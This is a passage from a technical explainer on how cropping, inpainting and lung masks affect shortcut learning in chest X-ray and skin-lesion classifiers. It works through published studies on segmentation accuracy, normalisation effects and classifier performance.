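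Brightness and contrast adjustments should also come after the crop, because text and borders affect them. The function in *data.py* that prepares the whole-image version for CXR-3 subtracts the average of all the pixels and divides by their standard deviation. If the pixels of a chest have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale from black (0) to white (1), a lung pixel of 0.4 becomes (0.4 − 0.5)/0.25, or −0.4. Adding a black border that fills a fifth of the image lowers the average to 0.4 and raises the standard deviation to 0.3, so the same lung pixel becomes 0. Cropping the border off afterwards would not undo its effect on the lung pixels. *Appendix A*, a technical description of two chest X-ray systems, deals with a related problem by smoothing the histogram of grey levels before setting the brightness, partly because white text distorts the histogram.

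Developers cannot reorder steps that took place in the hospital, such as setting the contrast from the collimator edge.

### Evidence from skin images

Skin images provide a more direct test of whether cropping helps. Dermatologists often mark the skin beside a suspicious mole with violet ink, so a network can learn to associate the ink with melanoma. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without the ink. They then cropped the images by hand around the lesion, which removed the ink. They ran all three versions through a classifier approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

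| Version | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Moles mistaken for melanoma (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms. The AUC fell much less, because the ranking of the lesions changes little if ink raises most of the scores. Reporting only the AUC would have made the problem look minor.

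Cropping removed nearly all the false alarms, and the classifier did better on the cropped images than on images that never had ink. Removing the ink cannot explain this second improvement. The lesion may have been easier to assess when it filled more of the image, or the surrounding skin may have contained other misleading features.

The classifier did this well without retraining, unlike the chest X-ray networks that were trained on whole images and that Sourget and colleagues tested on the lungs alone. One likely reason is that a close-up of a mole is still an ordinary photograph. A moderate fixed crop of a chest X-ray also still looks like a chest X-ray, so it may disrupt a classifier less than a mask would.

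Winkler and colleagues, however, had a person judge where the lesion ended in each image instead of using a fixed crop. Cropping the same percentage from every image would have left some ink behind and might have cut into some lesions.

Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag (2021), in *The Effects of Masking in Melanoma Image Classification with CNNs*, came closer to testing a fixed percentage. They trained networks to tell melanomas from moles in a public collection of 7,818 images. In one version, they blanked a border covering 30% of the image area, or about 8% from each side. In the others, they kept only a central circle, kept only the lesion and a little surrounding skin, or cropped the image to a rectangle around the lesion and enlarged it. They retrained the networks for each version and averaged the results over ten divisions of the data.

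| Version | AUC | Melanomas detected | Moles correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.948 | 76.3% | 93.3% |
| Border blanked | 0.937 | 78.1% | 89.9% |
| Circle only | 0.938 | 78.9% | 89.9% |
| Lesion only | 0.930 | 78.5% | 88.4% |
| Cropped to the lesion | 0.955 | 79.9% | 92.9% |

Blanking the border lowered the AUC by 0.011, a small but statistically significant drop. Nunnari and colleagues suggest either that the border contained a shortcut or that the healthy skin there helped with the diagnosis. It is unclear which explanation is right, because all the test images came from the same collection as the training images. If the border did contain a shortcut, a lower score on these test images would suggest that the remedy had worked.

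Cropping to the lesion removed more of the surroundings but did not lower the AUC. Nunnari and colleagues suggest that enlarging the lesion to cover nearly all of the network's input made up for the lost context. The small increase in AUC over whole images was not significant, and the comparison is slightly uneven because they dropped 173 images in which the software had outlined too small an area. In a second collection of only 170 images, the images cropped to the lesion had the lowest AUC (0.843, against 0.869 for whole images), but none of the differences was significant.

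A skin lesion is usually surrounded by plenty of skin that a developer can crop out. The lungs fill most of a chest X-ray, so a developer can crop much less and gains much less from enlarging what remains.

### Choosing the percentage

Neither the COVID-Net paper nor the two skin studies tested a range of crop sizes, so a developer cannot take a suitable percentage from them. The best approach is to measure a random sample of images from each hospital and each diagnosis. For each side of an image, the developer can record how far text, markers and borders reach in from the edge and how far in the lungs begin, both as percentages of the image's height or width.

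Cropping the top of an image works if the crop reaches at least to the bottom of the marker and no further than the top of the lungs. Suppose that in three images the markers reach 4%, 9% and 14% of the way down, and the lungs begin at 11%, 7% and 16%. An 8% crop removes the whole marker only from the first image, and it cuts into the lungs in the second. A 14% crop removes all three markers but cuts into the lungs in the first two images. No crop works for the second image, because its marker extends below the top of the lungs.

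Such conflicts are likely to be common, because radiographers place lead markers inside the beam and narrow the beam to fit the chest. In the Saudi audit of collimation by Aloufi and colleagues, the region of diagnostic interest filled 47% to 59% of the image, depending on the imaging centre. If that region were centred and had the same proportions as the image, the margin would be 12% to 16% on each side. A 10% crop would then leave the region intact in a typical image, but it would also leave any marker close to the patient, which is much harder to crop out than text that the console prints in a corner.

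Developers need to measure each hospital's images separately, because a crop that removes only some of the markers can make the shortcut easier to learn. Suppose two hospitals use identical markers, but one places them 5% down from the top and the other 12% down. Before cropping, a network has to use the marker's position to tell the hospitals apart. After a crop of 8%, only the second hospital's images have a marker, so the network can identify the hospital by whether a marker is present. When comparing crop sizes, developers should therefore check how much the share of surviving markers differs between hospitals and between diagnoses, as well as the overall share.

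Developers can train networks with several crop sizes, including no crop, and test each one on images from the training hospitals and from elsewhere. A larger crop has probably removed a shortcut if it lowers the internal AUC but raises the external one, or useful anatomy if it lowers both. Because cropping also enlarges the part of the image that remains, developers should also test blanking the same border without enlarging the rest, as Nunnari and colleagues did. They should train several networks at each setting, since chance differences between training runs could easily be as large as the effect of cropping a few percent of the image.

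A stricter test is to train a classifier to identify the source of the cropped images, and cropping alone is unlikely to pass it. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into a seven by seven grid, an average of 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital. Cropping out the outer ring of 24 regions would remove 14% from every side and still leave an average of at least 12 such regions. Swapping the remaining markers between images is a better test of whether the crop has dealt with the markers themselves.

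### Random crops and border detection

Random cropping removes a different part of the image each time the image is used in training. Suppose each crop keeps 80% of the width and height, and a marker lies 12% down from the top and 5% in from the left. The top edge of the crop falls somewhere in the top 20% of the image, so it lands above the marker 12 times in 20. The left edge lands to the left of the marker 5 times in 20. The chance that the crop contains the whole marker is therefore 0.60 × 0.25, or 15%. COVID-Net's training went through the images 22 times, so the whole marker would appear in about three of those passes.

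With random crops, the network has to learn to diagnose most training images without the marker, but the marker still predicts the diagnosis whenever it is visible. It is always visible if the trained classifier receives whole images. Random crops can also cut out a small sign of disease while the label still says that the patient is ill, which teaches the network to report disease in images that show no sign of it. They are best used alongside a fixed crop, which determines what part of the image the network receives after training.

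COVID-Net's code includes a mild form of this. It randomly shifts the training images by up to 10% and resizes them by up to 15%, filling any gaps with black. It also squeezes about 30% of them and adds black strips to make them square again. These artificial borders are added regardless of the diagnosis, so they give no information about it and may make real black borders a less reliable clue. The code also mirrors images at random, which reverses the letters and moves them to the other side. Sadre and colleagues left mirroring out when they trained their own networks because it is anatomically unrealistic.

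Border detection fits the crop to each image instead of removing a fixed percentage. Software finds the straight edges of the collimator shadow or film, or the outline of the body, and crops to them. The code for COVID-Net's sister project on CT scans uses a function called auto_body_crop. Finding these edges is easier in CT, where air surrounds the body, than in a chest X-ray, where the collimator shadow is blurred, noisy and sometimes tilted.

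Even if the software finds the border correctly, lead markers remain, because they are inside the beam. The software also crops more from images with wide borders, which are then enlarged more than those with narrow borders, so the border's width can still affect how large the patient looks. If the software fails more often on one hospital's images, more of that hospital's images keep their borders, which adds another difference between hospitals.

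### Painting over text

Some marks cannot be cropped off because they lie on the anatomy. In ultrasound, the operator places small crosses called callipers on the edges of an organ to measure it, and often adds text. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, studied networks that outline organs in pregnancy scans, a task called segmentation. One might expect segmentation to be less prone to shortcuts than classification, because the network has to follow the shape of the organ.

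Researchers used a collection of 3,775 scans to train a network on images with callipers and text. They tested it on two versions of the same test images, one with the callipers and text and one in which software had painted over them with a texture like that of their surroundings (inpainting). They scored the network's outlines with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared with the correct outline, divided by the sum of the two areas. It is given here as a percentage, so a perfect outline scores 100. Without the callipers and text, the score fell from 77.0 to 70.9 for the fetal head, from 82.1 to 78.9 for the abdomen, from 93.8 to 91.8 for the femur and from 76.3 to 71.8 for the mother's cervix.

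Inpainting may leave traces that disturb the network, which could account for part of this drop. A second test avoids this problem by comparing the same image before and after markings were added. Lin and colleagues took 110 video recordings in which the operator froze the picture and then added callipers and text. The network's outlines changed, with an average Dice score between the outlines before and after of 82 to 95, depending on the part of the body. For a network that they had trained on inpainted images, the score was 95 to 99. Inpainting the training images therefore made the network's outlines much less sensitive to the callipers, though the test does not measure whether the outlines were right.

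A similar approach should work for chest X-rays. Text detection software can find the letters wherever they are, including a marker 12% of the way down the image that a crop would miss, and inpainting keeps the whole lung. The software has to find nearly all of the markers, though, because if it misses one hospital's more often than another's, the remaining markers become a clearer sign of the hospital, as they do after a crop that is too small.

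The repair can also become a shortcut. A black rectangle still shows where the marker was, and even a good repair can leave a smooth patch that a network could recognise. Developers can guard against this by painting over random patches in images that had no marker, in similar places and equally often for each diagnosis. They can then train a classifier to tell repaired markers from random patches. If it succeeds, a network can still detect the repairs.

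### When centred images create a new shortcut

Cropping can also introduce a new shortcut if it leaves the object of interest in the same place in every training image. Lin and colleagues showed this with networks that outline skin lesions, which photographers usually center in the picture.

The shortcut arises from padding inside the network. A typical filter calculates each new value from a pixel and its eight neighbours. Pixels at the edge lack some neighbours, so the program surrounds the image with zeros. After one layer, the zeros affect only the outermost pixels, but each later layer spreads their effect at least one pixel further in. The network can therefore detect that a pixel is near the edge. If the lesions in the training images are always central, pixels near the edge are almost always healthy skin, and the network can label them as healthy from their position alone.

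Lin and colleagues cut each image in a public collection into quarters and kept one at random, so that many lesions touched the edge. A network trained on the original images did worse the further a pixel was from the centre, and hardly ever marked a pixel at the edge as part of a lesion. A network trained on the quarters did about equally well everywhere.

They recommend random cropping during training because it breaks the link between a pixel's position and its label. Padding the edges with a mirror image or copies of the nearest pixels instead of zeros might also help, but a model can still learn to recognise those patterns, though less easily. According to Lin and colleagues, fewer than 15% of papers on outlining skin lesions since 2014 used random cropping. Vision transformers do not pad images in this way, but their input usually includes the position of each patch, so they may be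 able to learn the same shortcut.

Lin and colleagues did not test classifiers, which score the whole image rather than label each pixel. A chest X-ray classifier should be less likely to ignore the edge, since its label does not depend on where the disease is. But a tight fixed crop brings the lung tops and lower corners close to the edge, where the zeros alter the network's calculations most. Developers who use a tight crop should check that the classifier still detects disease in these areas, for example by shifting test images a few percent in each direction and measuring how much the scores change.

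## How a lung mask is made and what the classifier then sees

A lung mask follows the outline of each patient's lungs, so it can remove a side marker that lies a centimetre from the lung. A fixed crop would have to cut into the lung to remove the same marker. But the mask depends on a second program to find the lungs first, and that program's mistakes change the image the classifier receives.

### From X-ray to masked image

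A typical pipeline has four steps:

1. A segmentation network estimates, for every pixel, the probability that it shows lung. The program counts pixels above 0.5 as lung.
2. The program deletes stray specks and fills small holes. Selvan, Dam and colleagues (2020), in *Lung Segmentation from Chest X-rays using Variational Data Imputation*, filled holes of up to 10 pixels in radius.
3. The program dilates the mask, growing it outward by a set number of pixels, so that it keeps a margin of tissue around the lungs.
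4. The program blanks everything outside the mask.

Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025) removed the smallest specks from the lung mask by shrinking it by 5 pixels. They then expanded it by 15 pixels for a tight mask or 50 for a loose one, leaving a margin of about 10 or 45 pixels. If an X-ray 43 cm high fills 1,024 pixels, the margin is about 4 mm or 19 mm. They wanted to keep the area around the roots of the lungs and nearby anatomy such as the heart's outline, which helps with some diagnoses. A wide margin can also keep a marker that lies close to the chest.

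The last step applies one formula to every pixel:

x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·c

Here x is the pixel's original brightness, m is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it, and c is the fill value, so pixels inside the mask stay the same and those outside become c. *Less Is More?* (2026), which prepares X-rays for a system that summarises radiology findings, uses black (c = 0).

Some programs skip the 0.5 threshold. *CXR-Net* (2021), a COVID-19 screening pipeline, keeps the probabilities as they are, so m can take any value between 0 and 1. If a program multiplies the image by such a mask, the result depends on how certain the network was. A white patch of pneumonia with a brightness of 0.8 and an m of 0.3 becomes 0.24, which may be as dark as healthy lung. A white marker with a brightness of 1 and an m of 0.02 becomes 0.02, or about 5 on a scale of 255 grey levels, which a person would not see but a classifier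 might still detect.

### How the software finds the lungs

The most common segmentation network is U-Net. Its first half shrinks the image in stages, so that each value summarises a larger area. This gives the network the context to tell a dark lung from the dark air beside the body. The second half enlarges the result to full size. Skip connections carry fine detail from each stage of the first half to the matching stage of the second, which keeps the outline sharp. *PCXR-Copilot* (2026) segments children's lungs with a variant called U-Net++.

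U-Net labels individual pixels, and its training does little to discourage impossible shapes. It can therefore label isolated patches outside the chest as lung or miss part of a real lung. To avoid this, Gaggion, Mansilla and colleagues introduced HybridGNet in *Improving anatomical plausibility in medical image segmentation via hybrid graph neural networks* (2022). HybridGNet always places 120 points, with 44 around the right lung, 50 around the left and 26 around the heart. One half of the network compresses the X-ray into a short code. The other half turns the code into positions for the points, using a graph network in which neighbouring points exchange information. The program then joins the points and fills in the outlines.

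HybridGNet draws each lung as one closed outline, so it cannot produce stray islands. It has learned what lungs usually look like and tends to draw a plausible shape even where the edge is not visible. When the researchers covered parts of the X-rays with black boxes, its accuracy fell more slowly than U-Net's as the boxes grew. Training it requires points that match from image to image, which few collections have. *Mask-HybridGNet* (2026) learns from ordinary pixel masks instead.

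MedSAM is a general-purpose tool, adapted from Meta's Segment Anything Model using about 1.57 million pairs of images and masks from ten types of medical imaging. The user draws a box, and the network outlines the object inside it. Miao and colleagues trained it further on 204 chest X-rays, shifting the boxes at random so that it would still work with imprecise ones. *Less Is More?* runs a successor, MedSAM2, with several slightly shifted boxes and keeps every pixel that at least one run labelled as lung. The mask is then less likely to leave out part of the lung.

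### Measuring a mask's accuracy

Researchers usually compare a mask with one drawn by an expert, using the Dice score, given here on a scale from 0 to 1. If A is the set of pixels in the software's mask and B the set in the expert's, then

Dice = 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|)

where the bars mean the number of pixels and A∩B is the set of pixels in both masks. Suppose the lungs cover 100 pixels and the software finds 90 of them and nothing else. The score is 2 × 90 / (90 + 100), or 0.947. If the ten missing pixels are scattered along the edge, they hardly matter. If they are the patient's pneumonia, the mask has deleted the disease, but the score is still 0.947.

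Stray islands in a mask also lower its Dice score very little. On JSRT, a Japanese collection with mostly mild abnormalities, U-Net had a higher average Dice score for the lungs than HybridGNet (0.981 against 0.974). But the greatest distance between the predicted and reference outlines in each image averaged 21.8 mm for U-Net, compared with 12.1 mm for HybridGNet. nnU-Net, a self-configuring version of U-Net, did best on both measures, with 0.984 and 9.6 mm.

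A high Dice score can also mean only that two masks follow the same convention. The two radiologists in the study by Bombiński and colleagues agreed at a median Dice score of 0.972, although both left out the parts of the lungs behind the heart and diaphragm. There is no standard for drawing these masks, and within one database some follow the heart and others follow the aorta or the spine behind it. Miao and colleagues reached a Dice score of about 0.984 with MedSAM, but a U-Net had drawn the reference masks before radiologists checked them, so the score partly measures agreement with another network.

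### CheXmask's quality estimate

Researchers who use the large public chest X-ray collections can download masks instead of making them. Gaggion, Mosquera and colleagues (2023), in *CheXmask*, trained HybridGNet on 911 X-rays and used it to produce 657,566 masks for five collections, including the NIH's, CheXpert and PadChest. Experts could not check that many by hand, so the researchers estimated each mask's Dice score with a method called reverse classification accuracy:

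1. Treat the X-ray and its predicted mask as a template.
2. Find the five most similar X-rays in a reference set that already has trusted masks.
3. Warp the template to fit each of the five, so that its mask moves with it.
4. Calculate the Dice score between each warped mask and the trusted one, and average the five scores.

If the original mask is wrong, the warped masks should be wrong too. To test this, the researchers made masks of varying quality with 12 U-Nets stopped at different points in training. The estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.94 and were usually slightly too low. The average estimate was between 0.83 and 0.85 in all five collections. When two physicians reviewed 50 images from each collection, the average Dice score for the lungs was between 0.95 and 0.98. However, the physicians corrected the software's outlines instead of drawing their own, which probably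 inflated the agreement.

Gaggion and colleagues recommend using only masks with an estimate above 0.7. They chose this cut-off after noticing that lower values tended to come from images that did not belong in the collection or were very hard to read. The worst included noisy images, side views mislabelled as frontal ones and, in PadChest, an X-ray of a mobile phone. According to the distributions they report, the cut-off removes between 1% and 5% of the images in the NIH collection, PadChest and MIMIC-CXR, and less than 1% in CheXpert and the Vietnamese collection VinDr-CXR. The cut-off catches unusable images well, but a mask that leaves out a patch of pneumonia may well pass.

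### Lung mask, box mask and lung-box crop

Once developers have a mask, they can blank everything outside the lungs, blank everything outside a rectangle around them (a box mask), or cut the image down to that rectangle and enlarge it (a lung-box crop).

| | Lung mask | Box mask | Lung-box crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and borders at the image edge | Removed | Usually removed | Usually removed |
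| Side marker | Removed unless it is in the margin | Kept if inside the rectangle | Kept if inside the rectangle, and enlarged |
| Heart | Mostly removed | Mostly kept | Mostly kept |
| Diaphragm | Only its upper edge shows, as the mask's outline | Kept down to the bottom of the rectangle | Kept down to the bottom of the rectangle |
| Lung outline | Becomes an artificial edge | Stays natural | Stays natural |
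| Size of the lungs in the image | Kept | Kept | Mostly lost |
| Blank area | Large | Smaller | None |

The lungs narrow towards the top, so the upper corners of the rectangle contain shoulder and neck, and sometimes a side marker. A lung mask would remove that marker, but neither box method would.

Rajaraman, Kim and Antani (2020), in *Detection and visualization of abnormality in chest radiographs*, made a lung-box crop by finding the lungs with a U-Net, cutting out the smallest rectangle that held them and rescaling it to 256 by 256 pixels. The rectangle depends only on the outermost pixels of the mask. If the software misses the bottom of one lung, the rectangle may not change, because the other lung reaches about as low. But a stray speck in the mask near a corner can stretch the rectangle enough to include the marker, so removing specks matters more for a lung-box crop than for a lung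 mask.

Cropping to a box around the lungs can still reveal the size of the mask, because resizing the crop can change the proportions of the anatomy. Suppose the box around a patient's lungs is 30 cm wide and 27 cm high. If fluid hides the lowest 7 cm of both lungs, the software may draw a box only 20 cm high. When both crops are stretched to the same square, the anatomy in the second is 35% taller relative to its width than in the first, and the ribs look further apart. Developers can avoid this distortion by scaling height and width equally, but then they have to add padding or include more of the surroundings.

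Masking and cropping can also be combined. Bae, Kapse and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Mechanical Ventilation and Mortality in COVID-19 Using Radiomics and Deep Learning*, segmented the lungs without the heart's shadow and then cropped the images tightly around them. This removes the heart and most markers and lets the lungs fill more of the network's input, but the classifier could still use the lungs' outline and the change of scale as clues.

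### What masking adds to the image

A lung mask creates a sharp edge that no X-ray machine produces. At the border of the heart, an ordinary X-ray goes from dark lung to white heart, but when the area outside the lungs is filled with black, the image goes from dark lung to black. A grey fill close to the average brightness of the lungs makes the edge fainter around healthy lung, but white, diseased areas still stand out against the grey.

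Masking also replaces everything outside the lungs with a single value. If the lungs cover 30% of an X-ray, this uniform area makes up the other 70% of the network's input. It affects the brightness of the lungs if the program normalises the image after masking.

Suppose the lung pixels have an average brightness of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and the fill is black. The table shows what happens to a lung pixel with a brightness of 0.4 if the program normalises with the average and standard deviation of the whole image.

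| Share of image inside the mask | Average of image | Standard deviation | Lung pixel after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| 20% | 0.08 | 0.17 | 1.84 |

Identical tissue looks brighter in the patient with the smaller mask. Every lung pixel now carries information about the mask's size, which a classifier could use without relying on the mask's outline.

Bae and colleagues instead rescaled each cropped image so that its darkest pixel became 0 and its brightest 1. This has a similar problem, because healthy tissue can look darker in a sicker patient. If the darkest pixel is already 0, a healthy lung pixel of 0.3 becomes 0.5 when the brightest pixel is 0.6, but only 0.33 when dense pneumonia has raised the brightest pixel to 0.9.

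Normalising before masking avoids both effects, but markers and text then influence the lungs' pixel values before the mask removes them. Nguyen, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *A Hybrid Decision Tree and Deep Learning Approach*, used this order at Mount Sinai, with a mask to remove corner text, devices, shoulders and the heart. The average could instead be calculated from the lung pixels alone, but haze throughout both lungs would raise that average, and subtracting it would remove part of the evidence of disease. Using the same fixed average and standard deviation for every image avoids all these problems, but does not correct for differences in exposure between hospitals.

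### When the mask leaves out the disease

Healthy lungs are dark on an X-ray because they are full of air, but dense pneumonia or fluid makes the affected parts as white as the heart or diaphragm. A network that has learned to recognise lungs by their darkness may therefore draw the boundary where the white area begins and leave the disease out of the mask. *Deep Learning-based Four-region Lung Segmentation in Chest Radiography for COVID-19 Diagnosis* (2020) describes this problem at the bottom of the lungs, where dense disease hid the border with the diaphragm and heart and the software underestimated the size of the lungs.

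Several studies have measured how well segmentation works on diseased lungs. Nishio, Fujimoto and Togashi (*Lung segmentation on chest x-ray images in patients with severe abnormal findings*, 2019) tested a standard U-Net on three collections, one of which they assembled from 65 NIH images with severe abnormalities. Selvan and colleagues trained a U-Net on X-rays without extreme whitening and tested it on 30 X-rays in which disease had whitened large areas of lung. Motamed and colleagues trained theirs further on 800 images from COVIDx.

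| Study | Test images | Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Nishio and colleagues | JSRT, mostly mild abnormalities | 0.979 |
| Nishio and colleagues | Montgomery, a tuberculosis screening programme | 0.941 |
| Nishio and colleagues | Severe abnormalities | 0.889 |
| Motamed and colleagues | COVIDx: healthy, pneumonia and COVID-19 | 0.835 |
| Selvan and colleagues | Extensive whitening | 0.73 |

If all the errors were omissions, a Dice score of 0.73 would mean that the software had missed about 42% of the lung. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the experts and training data differed. Nishio and colleagues also trained a separate network for each collection. The collection of severe cases supplied only about 52 training images and six or seven test images, so its lower score may partly reflect a lack of data. The result from Selvan and colleagues is the best guide to how a network trained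 on fairly clear lungs performs on images of very sick patients.

Tuberculosis gives more direct evidence that the outline depends on the disease. Two radiologists drew two kinds of mask for patients with a collapsed lung. An "air" mask covered only the dark part of the lung, and an "anatomy" mask covered the whole area where the lung should be, using the healthy side as a guide. HybridGNet's masks were much closer to the anatomy masks than to the air masks, while the gap was smaller for U-Net's masks. Gaggion and colleagues suggest estimating tuberculosis severity from the difference between the two networks' masks. If that works, a classifier given lungs masked by a U-Net can also learn something about severity from the outline.

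HybridGNet reduces but does not eliminate the problem. *CF-Seg* (2025) compared CheXmask's masks with radiologists' outlines for patients with pleural effusion in MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, and found that the masks left out part of the lungs, mainly on the right.

Such a mask removes evidence of the disease, and its shape can also become a shortcut. Suppose the software cuts off part of the lung in 40% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of healthy people. A classifier that detected only whether a piece was missing would have an AUC of (1 + 0.40 − 0.05)/2, or about 0.68. In Sourget and colleagues' experiment with eye photographs, a mask whose size depended on the diagnosis raised the AUC to 1.0. This shortcut depends on the segmentation software, so a classifier that relies on it could get worse after an update that makes the masks more accurate. Such a classifier would also tend to miss early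 pneumonia, which is too faint to change the mask.

Age can affect the mask in the same way. HybridGNet did much worse on patients under 18, who were rare in its training data. If most of the images with one diagnosis come from children, mask quality will differ between diagnoses even if the disease has no effect on segmentation.

### Masks that trace the whole lung

Dilating the mask cannot fix a large omission, such as the lowest 7 cm of a lung. A 19 mm margin is too small to recover it, and a wide enough margin would bring back the markers. The segmentation network therefore has to include lung in the mask even where it isn't visible in the image.

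Selvan and colleagues treated the white areas as missing data. They gave a U-Net a second encoder that compresses each X-ray into eight numbers. These cannot hold much detail but can describe the general shape of the lungs, and the network uses them along with its usual information to draw the mask. They also altered the training images by blanking half of the picture or adding blurred white discs that imitate disease.

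With ordinary training images, the extra encoder did not help (0.72, against 0.73 for the plain U-Net). With the altered images, the plain U-Net reached 0.82 and the new network 0.85. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on the altered images, which developers can do with any segmentation method. Nishio and colleagues raised the score on their severe images from 0.889 to 0.932 by tuning U-Net's settings automatically. They chose the settings that worked best on images from the same small collection, so the gain may be smaller on other images.

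*CF-Seg* changes the X-ray instead of the segmentation network. It generates a version of the image as it might look without the disease, then segments that version with an ordinary U-Net. This brought the masks closer to the radiologists' outlines. The pixels inside the mask still come from the original X-ray, so the classifier can see the disease.

The same problem occurs in CT, where Khiati, Brillet and Fetita (2026) found in *LungMend* that a widely used network leaves out cavities and dense areas in severe tuberculosis. They artificially damaged masks of healthy lungs and trained a generator to restore each one from the damaged mask and the surrounding bones. The generator is not given the brightness of the lung, so white tissue cannot mislead it directly. *Transplant-Ready?* (2025), which tests CT segmentation on patients with severe lung disease, defines the lung to be segmented as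 everything inside the pleura, including any fluid or abnormality.

Methods that rely on normal anatomy can also make an unusual patient look too normal. When HybridGNet was trained only on people with normal hearts, it tended to underestimate the width of enlarged ones. Among patients with enlarged hearts, its measurements of relative heart width had a correlation of 0.70 with radiologists' measurements, which rose to 0.85 after the researchers added such patients to the training data. For masking, drawing the lung too large is usually safer than drawing it too small, because the mask then includes some extra tissue instead of removing diseased areas.

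None of these studies tested whether a classifier could still predict the diagnosis from the new masks alone. A higher Dice score makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because the remaining errors may still be concentrated in sick patients.

### Discarding images with poor masks

Removing images with poor masks often removes the sickest patients. In *CheXmask*, estimated mask quality was lower for AP images, which tend to come from hospitalised patients who are hard to position and have cables across the chest. In the NIH collection and CheXpert, it also varied considerably with the diagnosis. The estimate depends on how well one chest can be warped to fit others, so a very abnormal chest may get a low score even if its mask is good.

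Bae and colleagues discarded five of the 174 X-rays from one hospital because of "indistinguishable lung fields". They wanted to predict which COVID-19 patients would need a ventilator or die, and patients whose lungs are too white to make out are probably at high risk of both. They kept other difficult images by reviewing every automatic mask and correcting the errors by hand, which was feasible for 611 images but would not be for hundreds of thousands.

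The 0.7 cut-off removes slightly more than 1% of the NIH collection, but only about 1.3% of the collection's images have a pneumonia label, so the cut-off could remove a substantial share of the pneumonia cases. Chapagai and colleagues, who used HybridGNet masks, had no usable mask for 325 of one network's 19,862 positive results on NIH images (1.6%). They had usable masks for all of that network's positive results at the other hospitals.

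Discarding these patients also makes a classifier look better than it is. Suppose 100 patients have pneumonia and the software cannot segment the images of ten. If the classifier detects pneumonia in 80 of the other 90, its detection rate is 89% among those 90 but only 80% among all 100. Researchers should therefore report how many images they discarded for each diagnosis and beam direction, and give the detection rate with those patients counted as missed.

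A hospital cannot discard a patient's X-ray because masking failed. If developers give the classifier the whole image in these cases, both in training and in use, it can learn that an unmasked image usually means a very sick patient. Sending these X-rays straight to a radiologist avoids that shortcut and provides a human reading for the patients who are probably sickest.

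## What lung masks and lung-box crops do to accuracy

A classifier trained on masked X-rays usually scores lower on its own hospitals' images than one trained on whole X-rays. The drop may be a good sign that the network can no longer rely on burned-in text, or it may mean that the mask hid real disease, such as pneumonia behind the heart. The most informative comparison also tested the networks on another hospital's images. The lung mask lowered accuracy there too, while a lung-box crop hardly changed it.

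### What a lower score can mean

As with a fixed crop, an external test can help show what the mask removed. Suppose masking lowers the internal AUC from 0.90 to 0.85. If the external AUC rises from 0.75 to 0.80, the mask probably removed a shortcut. If the external AUC instead falls from 0.85 to 0.80, the mask probably removed evidence of disease.

An external test can mislead, however. If the shortcut also works at the new hospital, removing it lowers the scores at both hospitals, which can be mistaken for a loss of evidence. The segmentation software may also make more mistakes on the new hospital's images, which would lower the masked network's score there even if the mask had removed no evidence at the training hospital.

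Researchers can avoid both problems with a shortcut-balanced test, in which the suspected shortcut is equally common among diseased and healthy patients. Suppose a test set has 100 patients with pneumonia and 100 without, and the word "PORTABLE" appears on 80 X-rays in the first group and 20 in the second. A network that detected only the word would have an AUC of 0.80. The researchers then keep 20 images with the word and 20 without it from each group, which lowers the word's AUC to 0.5. If masking still lowers a network's score on these 80 images, the mask must have removed something useful besides the word. That could be evidence of disease or a second shortcut that the test did not balance. The method is wasteful, since it discards 60% of the images in this example.

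### COVID-19 images from separate collections

Arias-Londoño, Gómez-García and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images*, compared three versions of more than 79,500 X-rays, including 8,573 of COVID-19 patients. The first was the whole image. For the second, they located the lungs with a U-Net and cropped the image to a square around them. For the third, they made the same crop and blanked everything outside the lungs. They trained a modified COVID-Net on each version to sort the images into normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia.

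In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021) ran a smaller test with the same three groups, using 2,678 X-rays from eight sources. They trained three common networks on whole images and on images masked and cropped to the lungs.

Both studies report the F1 score, which combines a network's detection rate for a diagnosis with its precision, the share of its positive results that are right:

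F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

The table gives F1 as a percentage. The figures for Teixeira and colleagues are averages over their three networks.

| Study | Version | COVID-19 | Other pneumonia | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arias-Londoño and colleagues | Whole image | 93.0 | 93.4 | 97.2 |
| | Lung-box crop | 81.4 | 84.9 | 93.1 |
| | Crop and mask | 78.6 | 87.4 | 95.7 |
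| Teixeira and colleagues | Whole image | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.3 |
| | Crop and mask | 81.3 | 88.0 | 91.0 |

In both studies, masking lowered the score for COVID-19 the most. The source of the images probably explains much of this. Arias-Londoño and colleagues took their COVID-19 images from three Spanish collections that supplied almost none of the other images. Teixeira and colleagues took 418 of their 503 COVID-19 images from the COVID-19 Image Data Collection.

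The scores for other pneumonia provide a rough check on this explanation. Teixeira and colleagues took 86% of their pneumonia images and 98% of their normal ones from the same collection, so an image's source was a weak clue to its class, and the F1 for pneumonia fell by about 2 points. Arias-Londoño and colleagues took about 87% of their pneumonia images from two hospitals that supplied no normal images, and the F1 fell by 6 to 8.5 points. The studies differ in other ways, but this is what one would expect if masking and cropping had removed clues to the source.

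In the larger study, cropping alone caused 11.6 of the 14.4 points lost for COVID-19. Masking the cropped images caused the other 2.8 but raised the scores for the other two groups. The crop removed most of the text in the corners, which the saliency maps for whole images had sometimes highlighted. The "whole" images had probably lost some text at the edges too, because the program gave the network only a central square of each image.

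The loss also depended on the direction of the beam. When Arias-Londoño and colleagues trained separate networks for each direction, masking and cropping lowered the F1 for COVID-19 from 96 to 83 on AP images and from 86 to 66 on PA images, where the beam enters through the back. The researchers suspect that they had too few PA images of COVID-19. Alternatively, patients well enough to stand for a PA image may have had fainter signs of disease, so the network may have relied more on shortcuts before masking and cropping.

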